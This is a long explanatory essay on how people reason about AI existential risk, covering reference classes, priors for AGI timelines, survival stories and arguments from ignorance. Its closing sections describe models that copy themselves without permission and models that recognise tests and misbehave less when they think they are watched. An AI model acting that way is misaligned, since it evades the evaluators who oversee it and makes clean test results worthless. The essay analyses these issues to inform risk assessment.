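Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied how people argue about AI outside organised debates. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of these conclusions, 209 were about existential risk. One of their comparisons is between the optimistic AI researcher Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy.

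LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He reaches this conclusion by three separate routes, one of which has four premises:

1. An AI that tries to manipulate someone will have to deal with that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart.
2. The assistant will block the attempt, much as a filter blocks spam.
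3. Throughout history, technological breakthroughs have led to countermeasures.
4. AI breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody can keep a decisive lead.

The first premise is a forecast, and it fails if attackers have better systems than ordinary people do. The third is reassuring only about dangers that people survive long enough to counter. Spam filters could be developed after spam appeared, but a countermeasure to extinction has to be ready beforehand. LeCun can answer that if development is gradual, early attacks will be weak and people will have time to learn from them. The fourth premise also gives a reason for concern, because a breakthrough that spreads quickly reaches more people who might misuse it. Refuting this whole argument would still leave his other two routes.

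Yampolskiy argues that no one can guarantee permanent safety from superintelligence, and he compares permanent control of it to a perpetual motion machine. He adds that with an existential risk, nobody gets a second chance. Permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has ever managed that with complex software, which his argument assumes but doesn't state. The system would also keep learning and changing itself, it could store parts of its code elsewhere, and no proof about its behaviour could be completely certain.

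That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't establish a high probability of catastrophe. No known law rules out a safe AI in the way the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion. Most bugs also don't kill anyone. Without a guarantee of safety there is some yearly risk, and the probability of catastrophe depends on how large that risk is. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century, while a risk of one in 100,000 a year adds up to about 0.1%, close to the median sceptic's estimate. Yampolskiy's premises are compatible with either figure.

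Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and about how bad extinction would be. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The participants in the institute's study divided in much the same way.

Across all the topics in the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average compared with 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that the pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study gave a reason why pessimists might feel that way. The reader argued that nobody has ever built human-level AI or a technology that could kill everyone, so sceptics can appeal to the record, while people who predict a break with the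 record bear the burden of proof because they have to explain why the future will be different.

Another reader accepted the explanation but didn't think it was an excuse. He replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that nobody earns credit for choosing a position that is hard to defend. If such an argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, he said, it probably isn't good enough.

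He is right that difficulty earns no credit. But the superforecasters' verdict is weaker evidence than he suggests, because most of what researchers know about forecasting accuracy comes from political questions that resolve within two years. The record doesn't clearly favour either side, since nobody has seen an AI wipe out humanity or seen humanity live alongside an AI that is smarter in every way. As LeCun's three routes show, extra premises can give a conclusion more support as well as more ways to fail, so having a few of them isn't a defect in itself.

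### Making sceptics explain survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive instead of how it might die. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of the premises, and the paper describes two main ways of rejecting each.

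| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Recent progress, money and talent all suggest that AI will go on improving |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world would have to agree, although each country gains by carrying on |
| Alignment | The goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity | Resources are scarce and people plan to control AI, so its goals may conflict with theirs |
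| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Ever more powerful AI requires ever more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

A sceptic might expect AI to reach a technical plateau because, as Pinker argues, intelligence is not a single quantity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, could be dangerous even without superintelligence. A sceptic might also say that today's methods can't produce planning, or that developers will run out of human data. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these obstacles may matter for decades but are unlikely to matter for millennia.

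A ban would have to last just as long. The options considered are a treaty like those on chemical weapons, a taboo like the one on human cloning, and controls on the specialised chips that large models require. Someone would also have to decide what the ban covers. A ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would be hard to define, while a ban on all machine learning would be clearer but much harder to accept.

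They say that this approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. That is fair to a sceptic who calls catastrophe extremely unlikely, but less fair to one who has only expressed doubt. Even a sceptic who makes that stronger claim doesn't have to say which survival story will come true, just as a host can be confident that a guest will arrive by train, bus, car or taxi without being confident about any one of them.

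The arithmetic favours sceptics more than the list of difficulties suggests. The four stories work like layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. If each has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, humanity survives about 94% of the time. The sceptics' figure of 0.12% requires each layer to hold about 81% of the time, while the concerned group's 20% requires only about 33%.

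Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out any significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in the stories. Confidence of 81% may be reasonable for some stories, but it seems high for a ban that has to last thousands of years. The participants in the institute's study had also largely ruled out the first two stories by expecting powerful AI this century. If a sceptic gives only a 10% chance that at least one of those two comes true, alignment and oversight must each have about a 96% chance of working to bring the risk down to 0.12%. She can avoid needing such confidence by arguing that AI might be powerful in the institute's sense without being powerful enough to threaten humanity.

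The layers may also fail together. A country that breaks a worldwide ban to get ahead probably won't be patient about safety testing either, so oversight should be less likely to work once a ban has failed. Someone who estimates each layer's chance of failure separately and multiplies the results will underestimate the risk.

These calculations only illustrate the structure of the argument, because the two groups were not measuring the same thing. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as ways of not surviving. The institute's sceptics were also much less confident about the long term, giving a 30% chance to a very bad outcome within a thousand years. *AI Survival Stories* is therefore a stronger challenge to someone who thinks humanity is safe indefinitely than to someone who thinks it is safe until 2100.

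### Counting the steps

A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that the two groups calculated the chances of opposite outcomes. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, estimate the chance of each and multiply them, an approach Teshi called "default-success". Concerned participants tended to do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive, which Teshi called "default-failure".

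Listing the conditions an outcome requires and multiplying their probabilities can make almost any outcome look improbable. Suppose a sceptic names four steps to extinction and gives each a 50% chance, which makes the chance of extinction about 6%. Someone worried about AI risk names four conditions for survival, also gives each 50%, and finds that the chance of survival is about 6%. One of the two outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. These add up to about 12%, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

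A common mistake is to estimate the chance of each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. Suppose an AI has to deceive its developers, copy itself, acquire money, gain control of weapons and defeat any resistance. If someone gives each step a 30% chance, the chance of all five is about 0.2%. But an AI that has already deceived its developers and copied itself is probably very capable, so the later steps should get higher estimates. If the five chances are 30%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the chance of all five is about 12%.

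Another mistake is to split a step in two without adjusting the probabilities. A step with a 50% chance can become two steps with chances of about 71% each, and the combined chance stays at 50%. If someone gives each half 50%, the combined chance falls to 25% only because the step was split.

People can also mistake alternatives for requirements. Suppose survival might come from careful companies, a technical solution to alignment or an international agreement, and each has an independent 40% chance of succeeding. Humanity's chance of survival is about 6% if it needs all three, but about 78% if any one is enough. Sceptics can make the same mistake when they show that one detailed route to extinction is improbable and forget that there may be others.

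The argument about survival stories challenges sceptics, but it has the structure they prefer. Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true, so destruction requires all four to fail. Yael, another concerned participant, thought instead that survival required many things to go right.

Which of them is right depends largely on whether people can recover from failures, which is also where LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree. If people usually notice and correct an AI's mistakes in time, a catastrophe requires a long series of uncorrected failures, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps to disaster is reasonable. If people might not recover from the first serious failure, survival requires every developer to avoid such a failure with every dangerous system, year after year, and multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival makes more sense. Each side therefore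 has to support its assumption about whether people will be able to recover.

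## Reference classes and starting probabilities for AI catastrophe

We can judge partly from the past whether people usually recover from a new technology's failures, but people disagree about which past cases to look at. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely Maya is to have a car accident this year. She is 19, lives in a quiet village and drives a sports car. Each year 2% of drivers in her village have an accident, compared with 6% of people with her model of car and 9% of 19-year-olds. She belongs to all three groups, so the insurer could start from any of these figures. It could also look only at 19-year-olds in the village who drive that car, but there are just four, too few to learn much from.

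Every case belongs to many classes, which give different starting probabilities, and the classes that match the case best usually have the fewest members. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Insurers can tolerate this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that an estimate of accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on which past data the insurer uses. Estimates from the classes people propose for AI differ far more, and some support opposite conclusions.

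### Four classes that people propose for AI

Someone who sees AI as another new technology will start with a low probability of catastrophe, because people have introduced electricity, aircraft, nuclear power and much else without dying out. A hundred technologies without an extinction are good evidence that fewer than about one in thirty causes one, but they can't show that the chance is as low as one in a million. The record is also weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because people could not have survived to observe a technology that killed everyone. AI resembles earlier technologies in that companies develop it for sale, customers complain about faults and engineers fix them. It differs in that no earlier technology could make plans or resist attempts to switch it off.

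Failed predictions of doom suggest a low probability too. In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, discusses the broader class of people who claim that their own cause is hugely important, and accepts that most of them must be wrong. Warnings about AI resemble other such claims because a small, committed group makes them and most listeners can't check the reasoning. Whether they differ depends on how good the reasons are. A forecast based on tests of existing systems deserves more attention than one based on a dream. Any past prediction of human extinction must also have failed, because people are still here to look back on it, and for the same reason no past technology can have caused extinction. Warnings of smaller disasters, such as pandemics and financial crashes, have sometimes come true.

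The third class, encounters between more and less capable species, suggests a high probability. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the extinction of less intelligent species by more intelligent ones swayed the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. People wiped out the dodo without hating it, and an AI might likewise harm people while pursuing something else. A probability is hard to derive from this class because rats and crows do well alongside people and most of the species people have met still exist. The largest difference is that people design AI systems, test them and decide whether to release them, and dodos had no such control over people.

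If AI researchers have repeatedly expected human-level AI too soon, current forecasts are probably too early as well. Today's forecasters work in the same field as their predecessors and have similar reasons for optimism, but they can point to systems that already do much of what earlier researchers only promised. Even if they are wrong about the date, that is little evidence of whether advanced AI would be dangerous when it came.

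### The most important century

Karnofsky wanted to answer people who found his forecasts "too wild". He used "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He put the chance of developing it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

He thinks the "too wild" reaction usually comes from a simple reference class. If a founder says her startup will become the next Google, listeners who find no flaw in her plan will still doubt her, because very few startups do. She has to explain what makes hers different. On this account, the burden of proof is the gap between a reasonable prior and the probability someone claims.

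Karnofsky gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history in one sense or another, which looks far above the prior. Humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years (500 to 50,000 centuries), depending on the definition. If their future is as long as their past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important, so the prior is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as he thinks it might, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

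Karnofsky then argues that this is not an average century. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive today are among the very first, which makes it more plausible that they live at an important time. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and begun to explore the solar system. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and he thinks it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than about another 8,000 years.

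He considers it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within 10,000 years. Dividing that among 100 centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance. Someone who starts there needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 176 to reach 15%, equivalent to slightly more than two independent pieces of evidence with a factor of ten each. But the 10% is a judgement rather than a count, and a reader who finds 0.1% more reasonable is back at 1 in 100,000.

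In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) thinks it quite unlikely that this is the most influential time ever. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so donors may do more good by investing it for their successors to spend, unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

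In the published version, MacAskill (2022) gives two arguments. One is that the claim is extremely unlikely before looking at the evidence, and that the evidence for it is too weak to overcome this. The other is that people's ability to influence events has been increasing, so later generations will probably have more of it. He accepts that there are strong arguments that this century is unusually influential, but not that it is the most influential. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises both arguments and says that the definition of influence has unresolved ambiguities.

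Other critics object to giving every century an equal chance. Some events can happen only once, and the chance of such an event next century depends on how long people have gone without it. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries, which suggests a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for the next one. Counting lives instead of centuries gives about 1 in 20, because roughly a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Defenders of the equal-chance prior reply that this method gives absurd answers to other questions. It would have given the first person a 1 in 2 chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow.

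Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different claims. An equal chance for each century suits a superlative such as "the most influential", since exactly one century must be the most influential. It doesn't suit extinction, which may happen early and leave no later centuries of human history. A sceptic who uses MacAskill's prior to dismiss an AI catastrophe this century also argues in a circle, because the prior is tiny only if humanity has a very long future. MacAskill himself separates the two claims, noting that if extinction were likely but nobody could do anything about it, the present would be dangerous without being influential.

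### Laplace's rule in numbers

The method of counting how long something has failed to happen goes back to Laplace. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. His rule of succession gives the probability that it will rise tomorrow as

(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

This is like adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. After three sunrises, the probability of a fourth is 4/5, whereas using the share of days with a sunrise would give 100%.

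*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort people were putting in and that nobody had succeeded. He asked what that person should believe.

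By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 65/66 that the next year will also bring failure, and the chance of failure in all 16 years to 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

Davidson thought this too high. The same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 an even chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious projects rarely succeed so fast. The answer also depends on how long one attempt is assumed to last, which is arbitrary. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if an attempt lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

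He kept the method but replaced the even chance with a much lower one, which he took from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | More than 1 in 3,000; perhaps 1 in 300 or even 1 in 50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that have transformed work and society | Less than 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
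| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1 in 100, or less than 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data, but they are also the least like AGI. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on roughly 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

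If the chance of building AGI in the first year of research is 1 in 300, it is 1 in 364 after 64 years without success. The chance hardly changes because 64 years of failure are unsurprising for a project that was likely to take centuries. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4%. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence against its arriving soon. Anyone who puts the chance much below 5% must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

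He then measured effort by researchers' working years and by computing power. Both were increasing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. Counting working years raised his central estimate to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%. After averaging over these approaches and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at the figures that Karnofsky quotes.

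| AGI by | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 1% to 18% |
| 2060 | 13% | 3% to 25% |
| 2100 | 20% | 5% to 35% |

The 4% estimate for 2036 drops to about 0.2% if the record of failure starts in 5000 BC, as a critic might propose because people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. This lower figure gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the twenty-first century. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the estimate rose to about 3%.

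A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the model, rejected the whole approach, arguing that there was never a clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI. Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of identical attempts. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that after a few decades the two models' yearly chances of success agreed to within a factor of two. This answers the objection about trials well, but the choice of 1 in 300 remains as uncertain as before.

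### Economic growth and past hype

Karnofsky takes the economic objection to his view seriously. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about 200 years, while he thinks transformative AI might make it grow by 100% a year or more. Nothing like that has happened before, and growth in the richest countries has been stagnating. He says this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

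Karnofsky answers by using a longer record. Over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and one model that projects the acceleration forward predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. A person who takes all of economic history as the reference class may therefore expect an explosion, while one who takes only the last two centuries will expect growth of a few per cent. Karnofsky admits that economists dispute whether the old data show steady acceleration, and that the model can't fully account for the industrial revolution. He uses the model to argue that explosive growth shouldn't be ruled out in advance, and it is strong enough to support that modest claim.

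Karnofsky also denies that AI has a long history of false alarms. According to the review he cites, excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier disappointment. The second boom, in the early 1980s, seems to have centered on commercial programs for narrow tasks. If so, the reference class of failed booms in human-level AI has only one clear member, which is too few to justify a heavy burden of proof. Karnofsky discloses that the review came from Open Philanthropy, as did the reports on growth and on AGI.

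His more general complaint is that some of these classes are too broad. If people refuse to believe any claim that sounds wild or self-important, those who do live in the most important century will wrongly conclude that they don't. A low prior always misleads the rare exceptions at first, but it usually does no harm. A lottery winner, for example, thinks she has almost certainly lost until she checks the numbers. The complaint is more serious for AI, because people might not get equally clear evidence before it is too late to act.

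### From the arrival of AI to catastrophe

Karnofsky's and Davidson's figures are priors for the arrival of very capable AI and don't measure the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Both date from 2021, and Davidson deliberately left out any evidence about how close researchers are to AGI.

Forecasts that include such evidence are now much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. These forecasts define AGI differently from each other and from Davidson. If the definitions matched, moving from his 20% to the experts' 80% would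 mean treating everything learned about AI itself as evidence with a Bayes factor of 16.

If powerful AI is more likely to arrive, everyone's estimate of catastrophe rises, but the ratio between the estimates stays the same. In the institute's earlier study, the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists came to roughly 0.13% for sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. With a 20% chance of arrival, the overall risk is about 0.03% for the sceptics and 4.6% for the concerned group. With an 80% chance, the figures are about 0.1% and 18%. Both are four times as high, and the concerned group's estimate is still nearly 180 times the sceptics'. Narrowing that gap would require a reference class for what happens after such an AI arrives.

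### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that no reference class exists for extinction from AI. Their main concern is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they can assess, so anyone who gives the government a probability must be able to justify it. They consider three ways to justify a probability and reject all of them for extinction from AI.

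The inductive method estimates probabilities from past cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these gives any information about the chance of building superintelligent AI or losing control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes some judgement. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, for example, a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. But they think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent than the Greek case was.

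The deductive method starts from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. Physics and data from nuclear tests then indicate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and there is no comparable theory of either.

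That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guesses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

A good track record can't show whom to trust about rare risks either. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But the two would disagree only about rare events, and by less than one percentage point, so their scores would be almost identical. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with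 another.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already believe in the power of AI are more likely to study it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that whoever wants to restrict freedom has the burden of justifying the numbers. That rule is reasonable for deciding on a restriction but poor for estimating the risk, since looking for errors in only one direction biases the estimate.

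In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast Doom Debates accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. The charge seems unfair if it means that they reject probabilities for unique events. They say they don't object to such probabilities in principle, but argue that the evidence is lacking in this case.

Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, gives a more practical reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities are clearer than words such as "negligible" and let people see how forecasts change. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 11 February they had reached 70%, while news reports were mixed, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was useful despite having no obvious reference class. But the question was settled within weeks, and Narayanan and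 Kapoor already accept that forecasters can show skill in geopolitics. The example doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% risk.

The best reply came from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, who pointed out that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what increases it. Their argument that the risk can't be estimated counts against a sceptic's estimate of 0.01% as much as against an estimate of 10%. It also doesn't show that governments should do nothing, since some precautions are worth taking across a wide range of estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such policies themselves.

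Another reader raised a problem with stating a single probability. An astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because people build it and make it more controllable as part of the same work. A 5% estimate might mean 5% with today's safety efforts or 5% after governments have reacted to the danger, and whether governments need to act depends greatly on which is meant.

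### Stating belief and plausibility separately

Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes asking for more than one number. He gives the example of estimating how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

- One side out of six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6. Lohn calls this *belief*.
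- Two sides definitely have no star, so up to four might have one. The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6.
- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the *probability* is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the three hidden sides. If you could see them all, belief, plausibility and probability would be equal. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly about the hidden sides rather than the roll. He suggests that experts divide their judgement into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, with the three parts adding up to 1. For the die, the parts are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

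In Lohn's scheme, the probability of catastrophe is the evidence for it divided by the total evidence for and against it, with ignorance left out. The same probability can therefore come from very different amounts of evidence and ignorance.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who claims to know everything relevant | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
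| Expert who claims to know almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

Both experts would answer "25%" in a survey. The second expert's figure depends on very little evidence. With slightly less, the formula would divide zero by zero, and she would have no probability to report.

Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group might agree about the evidence for catastrophe. Suppose both put it at 0.0005. If the sceptics put the evidence against catastrophe at 0.4995 and the concerned group puts it at 0.0015, their probabilities are 0.1% and 25%, close to those in the institute's study. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. The study didn't collect these numbers, so nobody knows whether the participants meant this. Lohn thinks it more likely that the groups also differed about the evidence for catastrophe.

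Belief and plausibility can often be read as lower and upper limits on the probability. Lohn warns that this reading can fail when experts contradict each other, and that there are several ways to combine their answers. For example, two independent experts might be 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they attribute the rest to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, since each has some evidence for it and neither has any against. If they attribute the rest to evidence that no catastrophe will occur, one common method gives a combined belief of 4.2%. Experts may also find it no easier to judge their own ignorance than a probability, and Lohn says that policymakers should be equally sceptical of both.

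His method does make it harder to treat either side's view as the default. With a single probability, less support for catastrophe means more support for safety. In Lohn's scheme, someone with no evidence has zero belief in either catastrophe or safety, and finds both completely plausible. It can then be true both that nobody has shown that AI will kill us and that nobody has shown that it won't.

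Suppose a government is considering a cheap precaution that is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, and its advisers agree with the sceptics in Lohn's example. Their belief in catastrophe is 0.05%, below the threshold, and its plausibility is about 50%, far above it. If the government acts only when belief passes the threshold, the burden of proof falls on the people warning of danger, and they haven't met it. If it acts unless plausibility is below the threshold, the burden falls on the people who say AI is safe, and they haven't met it either.

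## Arguments from ignorance and absence of evidence

Nobody has shown either that AI will cause a catastrophe or that it won't, and people on both sides sometimes treat their opponents' lack of proof as support for their own view. Philosophers call this an argument from ignorance, which infers that a claim is false because it hasn't been proved, or true because it hasn't been disproved. Textbooks usually list it as a fallacy, but a doctor reasons in much the same way when she sees no fracture on an X-ray and concludes that the bone isn't broken. She is usually right, because the X-ray would probably have shown a fracture.

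### From Locke to Walton

John Locke described the argument from ignorance in 1690 as a debating tactic in which one speaker demands that the other accept his proof or produce a better one. *Argument From Ignorance*, from the French research laboratory ICAR, quotes Locke's objection that nobody has to follow another man's way merely "because I know not a better". For example, a mechanic tells a driver that a noise comes from the gearbox, and the driver doubts it but can't suggest another cause. His silence shows that he doesn't know much about cars, but it isn't evidence about the gearbox.

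Leibniz thought Locke was too strict. He accepted the argument in cases of presumption, where it is reasonable to hold an opinion until someone disproves it. If the mechanic says only that he will start with the gearbox unless anyone has a better idea, the driver has little reason to object. As ICAR points out about a similar case, someone who proposes a working hypothesis doesn't claim that it is true.

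Later writers applied the name to a bolder inference, "this is true, because you cannot prove that it is false". ICAR traces the mistake to confusing "not proved", which describes what people know, with "false", which describes the world. Lander University's *The Appeal to Ignorance* gives two patterns of the argument, one concluding that a claim is true because it hasn't been proved false, and the other that a claim is false because it hasn't been proved true. It calls the argument sometimes persuasive but normally fallacious.

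Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance*, defends the argument from ignorance as a common and legitimate form of reasoning that people can also misuse. He says it needs an extra premise: if the claim were true, someone would know it by now, usually because a search would have found the evidence. The doctor can supply that premise, but the judges in the Salem witch trials, one of Walton's examples of misuse, could not. A woman's failure to prove that she was not a witch was not evidence against her, since an innocent woman had no way to prove it either.

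### How much a failed search proves

Walton's premise is a matter of degree, because searches range from careless to thorough. The probabilistic form of the argument takes this into account. When a search finds nothing,

new odds = prior odds × (1 − chance of detection if the claim is true) / (1 − chance of a false alarm)

The fraction is the Bayes factor of an empty search: the chance of finding nothing if the claim is true, divided by the chance of finding nothing if it is false. Someone who opens a wardrobe and sees no suitcase can be almost certain that it isn't there, because the chance of detection is close to 1. If she glances across a lawn and sees no earring, she should hardly change her mind about whether one is there.

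The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is exactly right when the chance of detection equals the chance of a false alarm, as it does when nobody has searched. It is nearly right when detection is only slightly more likely than a false alarm, and wrong when a search had a good chance of success.

In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander gives an example of a claim that nobody had investigated. In his account, doctors early in the covid pandemic looked for studies of whether the virus spread between people, found that nobody had done one, and announced that there was "no evidence" that it did. Nobody had any evidence against it either. Alexander contrasts this with a drug that nobody has tested against cancer. He would guess that the drug doesn't work, but only because most drugs don't cure cancer. In the formula, his guess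 comes from the prior, and the missing studies don't change it.

People can also fail to search for arguments. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes his own failure to do so. He had always worried more about climate change than about AI, which he had thought about much less and had partly avoided for fear of the moral responsibilities it might bring. Because he wasn't looking, his not knowing of a convincing case for the danger was hardly evidence that none existed. He now calls his old objections "layer-1 arguments", the kind that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. Having read more, he wants people to take the problem seriously but is too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk.

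### A clean safety test

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new AI model would copy itself to another computer without permission if it had the chance. Before testing it, they put the probability at 20%. Their test flags 90% of models that would do this and 5% of those that wouldn't. It does not flag the new model.

The prior odds that the model would copy itself are 1 to 4, and the Bayes factor for passing the test is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.105. Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.026, which is a probability of about 2.6%. Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would copy themselves, and the test misses 20 of those. It correctly passes 760 of the other 800. So 20 of the 780 models that pass would copy themselves.

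Now suppose the model can recognise tests and behaves well during them. If the chance of detection falls to 0.3, the test misses 140 of the 200 dangerous models. Then 140 of the 900 models that pass, or 15.6%, are dangerous. The evaluators see the same clean result as before, but it hardly reduces their initial probability that the model is dangerous.

| Chance of detection | Probability of danger after a clean test |
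|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6% |
| 0.6 | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | 15.6% |
| 0.05 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 20.7% |

At 0.05, detection is only as likely as a false alarm, so a clean result doesn't change the probability that the model is dangerous. The last row describes a case in which dangerous models are more likely than harmless ones to pass the test, so passing slightly raises that probability.

Repeating a weak test helps if the results are independent. With a detection rate of 0.3, evaluators would need eight independent clean tests to provide stronger evidence than a single clean test with a rate of 0.9. But a model that recognises the first as a test will probably recognise seven more like it. Evaluators may learn little about how a system behaves when it isn't being tested, even from enough clean trials to put a limit on its failure rate.

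### Models that recognise tests

This problem already arises in practice. Since 2025, AI companies and outside evaluators have reported that leading models can distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not perfectly. Some models write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial or that someone is probably testing them. In some experiments, models misbehaved less when they had written this, and more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test.

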